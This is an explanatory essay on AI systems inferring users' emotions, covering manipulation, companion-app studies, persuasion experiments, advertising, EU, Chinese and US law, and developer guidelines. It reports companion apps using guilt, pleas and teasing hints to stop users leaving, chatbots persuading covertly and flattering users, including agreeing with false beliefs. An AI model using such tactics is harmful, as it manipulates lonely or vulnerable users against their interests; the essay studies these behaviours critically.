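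### When does tact become manipulation?

An assistant can flatter a user without anybody wanting anything from her, whereas manipulation usually serves someone's purpose. People disagree about what counts as manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to avoid that process. This definition seems too lenient, because it counts an assistant as manipulative if it invents a reason, but not if it waits until a user feels lonely to make her a truthful sales offer.

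It is more useful here to define manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting her feelings rather than by giving her reasons she can weigh. Under this definition, a model that learned such behaviour from user ratings could manipulate people even if nobody at the company planned it.

Tact also responds to feelings, and people rarely mention it when they use it. A doctor who notices that a patient is frightened may slow down, choose gentler words and explain the treatment before the risks. The patient still learns everything she needs to decide, and she would probably approve if the doctor explained what he was doing. This suggests checking whether an assistant gives an upset user the same facts and options as a calm one, and whether its influence would still work if the user knew about it.

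The warm model that agrees about the flat Earth fails the first check. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to the second, in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for a particular position. Some saw a card quoting its instructions, including one to hide its goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but disclosing its intent made it less persuasive. This doesn't prove that the chatbot was manipulative, because people may also discount good reasons when they distrust the source. The second check is therefore more useful for raising suspicion of manipulation than for confirming it.

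### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

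In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's exit. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving so soon, and others pleaded with the user to stay or hinted at a secret. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used an emotional tactic.

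These results don't show that the companies designed the replies for this purpose. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and a clingy reply may have been part of a character's role. But Flourish shows that an app can let users leave without clingy replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion app for 15 minutes, choose a farewell message and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people only read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

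| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave, because it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

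All five tactics kept people longer. Curiosity explained why they stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. Ratings of enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after the goodbye. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of the people replied politely, as they might to a friend.

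The hint was the most effective tactic, and it didn't make people more likely to say they would quit. Companies therefore can't rely on complaints or cancellations to detect this kind of influence. In another experiment, it worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't require a long attachment.

The participants were paid strangers, and the most effective reply kept them only 82 seconds longer than the neutral one. People who are attached to a companion might stay much longer, or they might have learned to ignore such pleas. The apps also didn't need to infer an emotion, because the user had said goodbye. An app that could tell which users were lonely that evening might use the plea only with them, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test that.

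### Selling to people in a particular mood

Advertisers were interested in users' moods long before chatbots became popular. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless" or needed a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. The report showed that Facebook had presented this kind of analysis to an advertiser, but not that anyone had used it to choose an ad for a particular teenager.

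People often tell an assistant more than they would post on a social network, and AI companies differ on what advertisers may gain from this. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads, except those about topics such as health, religion or politics. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It said the ads wouldn't influence answers or appear near sensitive topics such as mental health, and that it wouldn't sell users' data to advertisers. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would remain ad-free.

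These promises still allow some uses of a user's mood. A company that never sells a conversation can still use it to choose which ad to show. Keeping ads out of conversations about mental health also doesn't protect a user who asks for a haircut recommendation in a way that suggests she feels ugly. An ad for cosmetic surgery would harm her more if the company had read her feelings correctly than if it had misread them. To keep ads away from people who are upset but don't say so, a company would have to infer that they are upset.

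### Does inferring an emotion make persuasion stronger?

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held on topics such as social media and the cost of living. In two conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size after each turn and was told to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it had neither the measurements nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations.

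In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant. But the conversations after disclosure always came last, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the drop.

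The experiment didn't check whether the model read people's emotions correctly. A fast pulse can come from anger, excitement or an uncomfortable headset. The instructions alone might also have made the model more persuasive. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and people may find statements more convincing than questions. In a pilot test, judges noticed an emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. So the measurements changed the replies, but the pilot didn't measure persuasion.

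A better experiment would give the model the same instructions every time but sometimes replace the user's heartbeat data with another person's. No such experiment seems to exist for bodily signals or for emotions inferred from text. So there is no good evidence yet that correctly inferring an emotion makes an AI more persuasive.

Research on other kinds of tailoring gives some reason to expect a small effect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that AI messages tailored to the recipient were much more persuasive than one generic message. Wei and colleagues cite other large studies with similar results, but also one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Emotional messages don't have an obvious advantage either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two studies in which they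 seemed less persuasive than logical arguments.

Hidden persuasion can also be weak in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing this aim. It moved opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into a debate.

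Even strong persuasive effects tend to fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points right after a conversation, but that only 1.9 points remained at a follow-up, typically ten months later. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign could use it.

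These findings are reassuring about political opinions, but less so about the situations in which a user's mood matters most. An economic policy may rarely come up in eight weeks of ordinary chats, while a user's loneliness could affect every conversation with an AI companion. An app designed to keep her chatting another minute or sell her something tonight doesn't need to change her beliefs for ten months. The experiment with goodbyes, in which a single sentence changed what people did, is a better guide to such cases.

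### Learning your feelings from the system

Some harms may develop too slowly for any of these experiments to detect. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, propose treating harms that arise because humans have emotions as a separate class of AI safety problems. They include systems that detect emotions, systems that provoke them (such as recommendation feeds) and systems that do both in conversation. They describe three types of harm:

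- **Relational harms.** Users may become attached to a system that risks nothing in return, or lose patience with the friction of human relationships. Other people can be harmed as well. If an assistant persuades Maria that her colleague is a thief, he suffers the consequences without ever having used it.
- **Fairness and bias harms.** A system may regularly misread the feelings of a particular group, for example by taking women's anger for sadness. People who expect this may start to censor what they express.
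- **Affective self-alienation.** A person's emotional responses may gradually come to reflect how the system has shaped them rather than her own history and values.

Self-alienation is the most unusual of these, and it could begin with a label. Suppose an assistant tells a user before every presentation that she sounds anxious. She used to think of the feeling as excitement, but after a few months she calls it anxiety too. If Barrett is right that people make emotions partly from learned concepts, the label may have changed what she feels. On Ekman's theory, she may still be excited but have learned to mislabel the feeling. In either case, she might start turning down invitations to speak.

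This harm would be hard to notice because it would look like an improvement. Once the user calls herself anxious, the assistant's readings agree with her self-reports, and a developer who compares the two will conclude that the assistant has become more accurate. The user may also feel that it understands her unusually well. Ifländer and colleagues similarly warn that self-reports can't fully reveal these harms.

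They also argue that misclassifying an emotion denies the person's experience and amounts to "a sort of emotional gaslighting". That term seems too strong for an assistant that says "You sound frustrated" and accepts a correction. It fits better when a system keeps acting on a label that the user can't see or has already rejected.

*Affective AI Safety* presents a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and nobody has yet shown that assistants change people's feelings in this way. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the assistant one of two plausible labels, such as "anxious" or "excited", to use for a user's ambiguous feelings. Some weeks later, they would ask each user to describe a similar moment in their own words, before the assistant had commented on it.

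## What do laws and developers' own rules allow or require?

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed legal rules on emotion inference, but they don't cover typed text. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural features, such as their face, voice or way of walking. A company therefore operates an emotion recognition system if it infers from a user's voice that she is furious, but not if it infers this from what she types.

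The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes other emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Anyone who uses such a system must also tell the people exposed to it that it is operating.

The lawmakers explain their suspicion in recital 44, an introductory passage that lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings of the technology. Barrett and colleagues had looked for the same three properties in their 2019 review of facial expressions, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite an article about that review. The review is good evidence against relying on cameras, but it didn't examine written messages. Accuracy can't justify exempting text, since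 readers and models often misjudge what writers feel. The Act's other concern, that emotion recognition intrudes on privacy, may explain the exemption better, because people have more control over their words than over their pulse.

### Text, voice and a pupil's face

If someone types "Fine. I'll redo the whole report tonight," an assistant may infer from the words that the writer is frustrated without triggering any of the Act's rules on emotion recognition. The European Commission lists sentiment analysis of written text as an example of what the ban doesn't cover, but it treats the way a person types as biometric. An employer could therefore search staff messages for resentful wording without breaking this ban, but couldn't infer resentment from the rhythm of their typing. The search might still break privacy or employment law.

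If the user speaks the same sentence, the assistant can infer her emotion from the words, the tone or both. Software that infers anger from pitch or volume meets the definition, even if the company calls the anger an "attitude". Software that interprets only a transcript probably doesn't. The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the rules don't cover a system that infers from her voice that she is tired.

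Modern voice models make the boundary harder to apply, because the definition depends on a system's purpose. A model that takes in sound directly may respond to an angry tone even though nobody built a separate emotion detector. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) don't treat language-based AI companions as high-risk in general, but a companion might qualify if its maker intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A developer who advertises an assistant's sensitivity to tone would have more trouble denying that purpose than one who never mentions it, even if the two assistants behave identically.

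The rules also depend on where emotion-recognition software is used. A call centre may analyse customers' voices for anger, but it may not track its employees' emotions in the same way, even on the same call. The European Commission would allow the software for an employee's own training if the results never reach the people who assess or promote her. It would not allow a company to monitor the emotional tone of its teams' video calls, even to prevent conflict.

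The ban also covers schools that use a tutoring program to infer pupils' interest or attention from their faces. A school may track where pupils look during an online exam, for instance to detect forbidden notes, as long as the software doesn't also infer anxiety. The ban doesn't apply when a family chooses to use a language app with the same emotion recognition at home, but it does if a school requires the app.

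| System | Banned? | Must people be told? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that infers frustration from typed words | No | Not under the emotion rules | Not under the emotion rules |
| Software that infers anger from customers' voices | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same software used to monitor employees | Yes | – | – |
| Tutor that a school uses to infer interest from pupils' faces | Yes | – | – |
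| The same tutor that a family uses at home | No | Yes | Yes |

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. A student with autism may use emotion recognition as an aid, for example to understand classmates' feelings. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress in workers who handle dangerous chemicals, but not in the workforce generally. Systems that detect burnout or depression at work or school remain banned, according to the European Commission. A school therefore can't use ordinary face-reading tutoring software to look for depressed pupils, but the ban wouldn't stop the school from looking for signs of depression in their typed messages.

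Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign. The definition of an emotion recognition system includes them, but the wording of the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to exclude intentions, while the European Commission thinks it covers both. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

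### Which rules apply in December 2026?

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duty to inform people since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that companies need in order to comply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind.

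For another year, a company can sell a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. After that, according to the draft guidelines, it will have to meet them even if only the wearer sees the results. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt, for instance if they do only a narrow task, but not if they profile people. The European Commission describes profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Estimating how angry a customer is seems to fit that description, so few emotion recognition systems are likely to be exempt.

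The duty to inform people already applies, but it requires little. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company can use a pop-up before a computer game to inform players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. People, including children, must be informed no later than their first exposure to the system, and the duty also covers software that analyses recordings afterwards. The Act doesn't require the company to explain why it uses the system. The notice also doesn't have to inform a player that the system has just labelled her angry, which she would need to know to correct the label.

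### Manipulation and privacy law

The Act's bans on manipulation cover text as well as voice. One prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The other prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A distorting effect on behaviour is enough, even if the system wasn't designed to have one.

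A companion app that encourages an isolated user to harm himself could well meet these conditions. A plea that keeps a paid study participant in a conversation for another minute probably wouldn't, because the harm is small. The list of vulnerabilities also doesn't include loneliness or sadness, although a lawyer might argue that severe isolation is a social situation. According to the European Commission, a company that personalises advertising using emotions inferred from customers' voice messages doesn't break the workplace and education ban, but could still break the bans on manipulation.

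The European Commission stresses that informing people about an emotion recognition system doesn't make it lawful. A company using one must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers information about an identifiable person whatever signal it came from. If an assistant stores the note "gets upset about rework" in a user's profile, the note is personal data. The company needs a legal basis for keeping it, and the user can ask to see it and have errors corrected.

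Under the GDPR, companies may process sensitive data, including data about mental health, only under particular exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. An inference that a user is suicidal is probably health data, while an inference that the user is frustrated probably is not, so the strictest privacy rules apply to the inference that could matter most for the user's safety. Biometric data count as sensitive only when a company uses them to identify someone. An analysis of a caller's voice for anger may therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR, according to the draft high-risk guidelines.

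The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which is hard to apply to an emotion. If a company's software records that a user was upset and she says she wasn't, the company might delete the record, or it might argue that the record accurately states what the software estimated. That argument would make the right to correction almost useless for inferred emotions, because even a wrong estimate can be recorded accurately.

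### Laws that call for detection

In China, by contrast, regulators published draft rules in December 2025 for "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning systems that imitate human communication and interact emotionally with users. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft required these systems to detect "emotional distress or dependency" and intervene. If a conversation involved suicide or self-harm, the provider had to use prepared responses, bring in a human operator and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

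This goes well beyond reacting to what a user says. Dependency is a pattern over time, and a dependent user may not recognize it, so a provider would have to infer it from something like how long and how often she talks to the system.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government agencies issued China's final rules on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, had noted that the draft might cover only AI companions or almost all chatbots. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes the final rules as covering "continuous emotional interactions", which suggests that an assistant wouldn't fall under them just because it once sympathised with a user about a report. Providers may not generate content for minors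 that could trigger extreme emotional responses. According to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, providers are liable for violating the final rules. The detection requirement quoted above comes from the draft, so it is better evidence of what the regulators wanted than of exactly what providers must now do.

New York and California require less inference. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses, and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

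Both laws therefore depend on what users express, and neither requires companies to monitor sadness, anger or dependency. But users can express suicidal thoughts indirectly. When the user asks for help with a goodbye letter to her sister, a court could decide that her messages together express suicidal thoughts, or that she has only asked for help with a letter. Because California lets users sue, an operator worried about lawsuits has a reason to treat such messages as expressions of suicidal thoughts.

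New York's law also defines emotion recognition differently from the AI Act. Its definition includes software that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video, so it can cover sentiment analysis that the AI Act's definition leaves out.

### Can a developer satisfy both kinds of rule?

In Europe, inferring a user's emotion from her voice brings extra duties, while the Chinese draft would have made it a violation not to notice her distress. A company that offers one companion app worldwide can avoid most of this conflict by looking for distress only in words, including transcripts of speech. The app would then stay outside the EU's emotion recognition category and could still meet American requirements about what users express.

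Using only transcripts may sacrifice little, because tone of voice barely helped models judge how stirred up speakers felt. But a system that does this may miss someone who says "I'm fine" while crying. The European rules don't forbid a companion app for adults at home from using evidence such as crying, but they make using it more expensive.

The conflict is harder to avoid in schools. A tutoring system with a camera may be the only system that could detect a pupil's despair, but the EU bans that use unless the system qualifies for the medical or safety exception. The evidence on faces makes the ban easier to defend. A face-reading system might miss many depressed pupils and flag others who were only concentrating, and teachers might then question them. Pupils also couldn't easily refuse to take part.

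None of these laws requires a minimum accuracy for inferred emotions. The AI Act comes closest. From December 2027, it will require high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their makers to state that level in the instructions. The rule sets no number and doesn't cover emotions inferred from text alone. It also leaves open whether accuracy means agreement with users' own reports or with observers' labels.

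New York requires reasonable efforts, which a company might claim to make with a simple list of alarming phrases. California demands more, requiring evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but sets no limit on missed cases or false alarms. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number doesn't show whether the referrals went to the right people or how many people at risk were missed. A better report would include how many conversations human reviewers checked, how many alarms they confirmed and how many cases they found that the detector had missed.

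### What developers ask of their models

Developers' own documents cover situations that the laws leave open, such as what an assistant should do when a typed message merely sounds sad. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to be empathetic but not sycophantic, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however a user phrases the question. When a request is unclear, a model should consider stating its assumptions or asking the user to clarify. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world relationships, under which models should avoid language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

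Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse this on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude may appeal to a person's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should be suspicious of any way of influencing someone that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The constitution warns against unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on indirect evidence. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list outputs to avoid, such as instructions for suicide.

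Developers' rules are more useful than the laws for ordinary conversations, because they apply to text and address reliance and flattery directly. A rule that facts shouldn't depend on phrasing would forbid an assistant from agreeing that the Earth is flat just because the user is sad. But the Model Spec and the constitution leave much to the model's judgment. Neither specifies how confident a model must be that a user is upset before it changes its reply, or what error rate its developer would accept.

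Developers' rules describe how companies want their models to behave, which isn't always how the models do behave. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, handled whole conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than single messages. Researchers have tested how models respond to crises and whether they flatter users much more than they have tested everyday inferences about emotion. To test those inferences, they could send an assistant ambiguous messages, such as "Fine", and count how often it names or acts on a feeling that the people who wrote the messages say they didn't have.

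*KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports on tests by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, which found replies that fit poorly with the companies' stated aims. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI told a 13-year-old that her message made them sad and that they were delighted to help her. Meta AI told a user that their meal together in the kitchen was a lovely moment for it too. In another test, ChatGPT replied that what the user had described could fit depression, particularly a mild or moderate form.

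These are selected examples, so they can't show how often such replies occur. The reply about depression is the clearest case of emotion inference because it infers a possible illness from what the user described. It might prompt someone to see a doctor or persuade a healthy teenager that she is ill. If the user typed the description, the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't apply to that reply, although the Act's drafters worried about the same kind of uncertain inference from faces.

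## Does the scientific dispute mean assistants should not infer emotion?

The drafters of the AI Act gave the weakness of the science as one reason to restrict emotion recognition from faces and voices. The same reasoning could apply to assistants that interpret text:

1. Scientists have no validated way to tell what an individual feels.
2. Systems should not act on unvalidated readings of people.
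3. So assistants should not infer users' emotions.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the second premise is about acting on an inferred emotion and the conclusion is about inferring one. At most, the premises imply that assistants shouldn't act on the emotions they infer, which would still rule out much of what assistants do now.

### Who argues for restraint?

The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (Crawford et al.) recommended that regulators ban "affect recognition" in important decisions about people's lives, because the technology has "contested scientific foundations". Its examples included job interviews, insurance prices, and assessments of patients' pain and students' performance at school. But the report defined affect recognition as a kind of facial recognition, so the proposed ban didn't cover inferring emotion from text.

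In a 2021 essay for Time, Crawford argued that AI systems need the kind of rigorous testing that many countries require for medicines and vaccines. She overstated the evidence when she wrote that a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues had found "no reliable correlation between facial expression and genuine emotion". The review did find links between the two, but they were too weak to diagnose an emotion from a face.

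Her comparison with medicines also weakens the argument that assistants should not infer emotion because scientists disagree about it. Researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors recommend it because trials show that it does. By that standard, a system that infers emotions would need good test results but would not have to wait for scientists to agree on a theory of emotion.

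Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey are also critics, but they don't call for a ban. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), they doubt that computer scientists' models of emotion can produce "ground truth" about what people feel. In an earlier paper, *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* (2019), they warn that a model meant to describe emotions can end up prescribing them, because people adjust to its supposedly objective measure. That paper also draws on work on emotionally aware assistants for people with dementia, so they probably don't oppose all such systems. According to Royer (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*, they think it is "unhelpful" to point out that theories of emotion differ without asking how the differences affect design and use.

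The first premise doesn't depend on the dispute between theories, because both sides accept that a face is weak evidence of what an individual feels. Inference would still be possible if Barrett were right. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, points out that even if people construct their emotions, a system needs only enough regularity to sort them into broad, practical categories. Researchers can measure how often a system's inferences match people's own reports without first agreeing on what anger is.

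### Words and context

Most of the evidence behind the first premise concerns faces, but a chat gives an assistant other information about the user. In an essay quoted by Futurism, Crawford objected that emotions depend on "all the manifold contexts that live outside the AI frame". Barrett made a similar point in a passage from The Atlantic reposted by the Association for Psychological Science, saying that facial movements and tones of voice have "relational meaning" and no inherent emotional meaning. Cameras miss most of this context, but users describe some of it in conversation. A user who writes that her landlord has kept her deposit again has told the assistant what happened, who did it and that it wasn't the first time.

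This reply is partly right, since the companion app PAIR could judge valence fairly well from people's descriptions of their day. But activation and specific emotions have proved harder to judge from text. *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) lists people's goals, expectations and past histories among the things a system needs to consider, and a chat includes these only if the user mentions them.

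The first premise is too broad when applied to text, but it still holds for many specific judgments, such as whether a short message expresses resentment. Even if tests show that an assistant estimates valence accurately, it may not be able to detect resentment reliably.

### The comparison with human inference

It can seem unfair to hold an assistant to a higher standard than a friend. People also misread each other's emotions, and they are not expected to stop inferring them. Human readers did slightly worse than language models at labelling social media posts by emotion.

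However, people can limit the damage from a wrong guess. Prégent describes human readings of emotion as provisional. Someone might think a friend is angry, notice that she only seems tired, and ask her. An assistant can also ask and revise, but users can correct it only if they know what it has inferred. The company running the assistant could also store its guesses in a database or use them to sell advertising, which a friend doesn't usually do.

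A company's system can also repeat one mistake across millions of users, a risk of what Crawford called "human analysis at scale". Suppose each of a blunt woman's five friends has a 20% chance of mistaking her bluntness for anger, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five misread her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose an assistant also misreads 20% of blunt users, but always the same ones, because of how they write. Its average error rate is no higher than the friends', but it misreads those users every time they write.

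Real errors fall somewhere between fully independent and perfectly repeated. Ong describes two commercial face-reading programs that consistently rated African American sportsmen as showing more negative emotion than white sportsmen, even after researchers controlled for how strongly the men smiled. This evidence is about faces, but text systems can make consistent errors too. If a user's writing style causes the error, switching to another assistant might not help, because interpretations of emotional situations vary less between language models than between different groups of people.

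Scale also has an advantage. A developer that finds its assistant mistaking bluntness for anger can correct the error for every user, whereas people who make the same mistake have to be corrected individually. But the developer has to look for the error, and the users it affects may not realize there is anything to report.

People aren't always free to act on their guesses about emotion either. After 11 September 2001, the US Transportation Security Administration set up SPOT, a programme to find terrorists by looking for travellers who showed stress, fear or deception. It relied on trained officers who watched passengers, although Futurism calls it an algorithm. SPOT cost $900 million, and Futurism reports that there is no evidence it worked. Critics objected to it because an officer's wrong guess could get an innocent traveller searched or questioned.

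The right human comparison therefore depends on what the system does with its guess. An assistant that chooses gentler words is like a tactful friend and can reasonably act on weak evidence. Software that rejects job applicants it judges to be nervous is more like the airport officer, and its developer can't defend its errors by pointing out that friends make mistakes too.

### Inference as part of understanding

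A complete ban on inferring emotion would also make an assistant worse at understanding language. In Bonard and Cortal's example, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid her back. Mary answers, "He forgot to go to the bank." Peter understands that she means no, although her sentence doesn't literally mean that. Bonard and Cortal compare listeners to detectives who look for the simplest and most likely explanation of the evidence.

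People also interpret emotional remarks this way. If a user writes, "Great, it crashed again," an assistant that takes "great" literally will misread her as pleased. It has to infer that she isn't before it can recognise the complaint and help with the crash.

Supporters of restraint can answer that inferring a user's mood differs from using the inference, and that a developer can still forbid storing it or passing it on. Prégent makes a similar distinction for institutions, and thinks regulators should ask how much authority an institution gives to inferences about people's feelings as well as whether it collects the data. A preprint, *A Minimal Declaration on Emotional Interpretation Rights*, uses the term "affective sovereignty" for people's autonomy over their own emotions and over how others interpret them, and applies the idea to chatbots such as Replika as well as to face-reading software.

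This answer works well for stored notes and advertising profiles, but less well for the reply itself, because the assistant can't interpret "great" without the interpretation affecting what it writes. It is more practical to distinguish between using an inference to work out what the user wants and using it to decide how to treat her. Interpreting her message as a complaint is the first kind of use. Deciding that she is too upset to hear that her own code caused the crash is the second, and it needs much better evidence.

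### The cost of holding back

The second premise, that systems shouldn't act on unvalidated readings, doesn't account for the harm that not acting can cause. An assistant that never infers distress will help a suicidal user polish a farewell letter if she doesn't mention her plans.

Some researchers see a broader need for emotion inference. Ong recounts that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, told a major AI conference in 2020 that inferring emotions is critical to giving AI systems goals that match people's own. People's reactions are evidence of what they want, which supports his view. But a system that learned only from signs of pleasure could learn to flatter people, so Russell's argument supports learning about people's interests rather than simply making them feel good.

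Defenders of restraint can also point out that an assistant can be patient with everybody, or ask a user how she is, without inferring anything. How much harm restraint does therefore depends on which responses the assistant gives up. A user may lose very little if it stops adjusting its tone to her supposed mood, since no study has yet shown that this adjustment helps. But someone may die if the assistant stops responding to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

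The second premise would be better if it extended the reasoning about crisis alarms to every emotion reading. The evidence a system needs would then depend on how much harm a mistaken response would do and how much harm would come from not responding. The revised argument still rules out rejecting a job applicant because of an unvalidated reading, but it no longer implies that assistants should never infer emotion.

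### What if the readings were accurate?

Even a system that read emotions correctly could do harm. Prégent imagines "ideal" systems that combine signals, such as those from the face, voice and body, to reliably infer what people feel in real time. She argues that this accuracy wouldn't automatically justify using the systems and could sometimes be a reason to restrict them.

Her argument starts from what people do with emotional expressions. A man who apologises while still irritated may mean his apology. By softening his voice and lowering his gaze, he acknowledges that he did wrong and commits himself to doing better, and the irritation may pass later. If a device reveals his irritation to the other person, she may reject the apology. Similarly, a worried nurse can calm a patient, and a frustrated teacher can encourage a struggling student, as long as nobody reveals the worry or frustration.

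Prégent calls the difficulty of seeing other people's feelings "epistemic friction". It leads people to interpret each other, ask questions and change their minds. It also lets them express forgiveness or patience that they don't fully feel yet but are trying to develop.

Prégent's argument is about systems that monitor several signals at once, but a similar case can arise with text. Suppose Maria writes to her colleague, "No hard feelings about the slides." He pastes the message into an assistant and asks whether she is still angry. If it correctly answers yes, it may spoil her attempt to move on. An assistant that notices Maria's irritation while helping her write the message doesn't reveal it to him. Her argument therefore counts more against analysing other people's feelings than against responding to the user's own, though Prégent says that using these monitoring systems on oneself raises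 separate concerns.

One objection is that social norms could adapt, as norms about privacy have adapted to earlier technologies. Prégent replies that the new practices wouldn't serve the same purpose. If people judged apologies by a device's output, nobody could take responsibility for a wrong before they felt remorse.

This seems too strong, because close friends often recognise a grudging apology and accept it anyway. But a friend can doubt her impression or choose not to mention it. The damage comes mainly from trusting a system's output over what the person says and does, which could happen even if the system were inaccurate.

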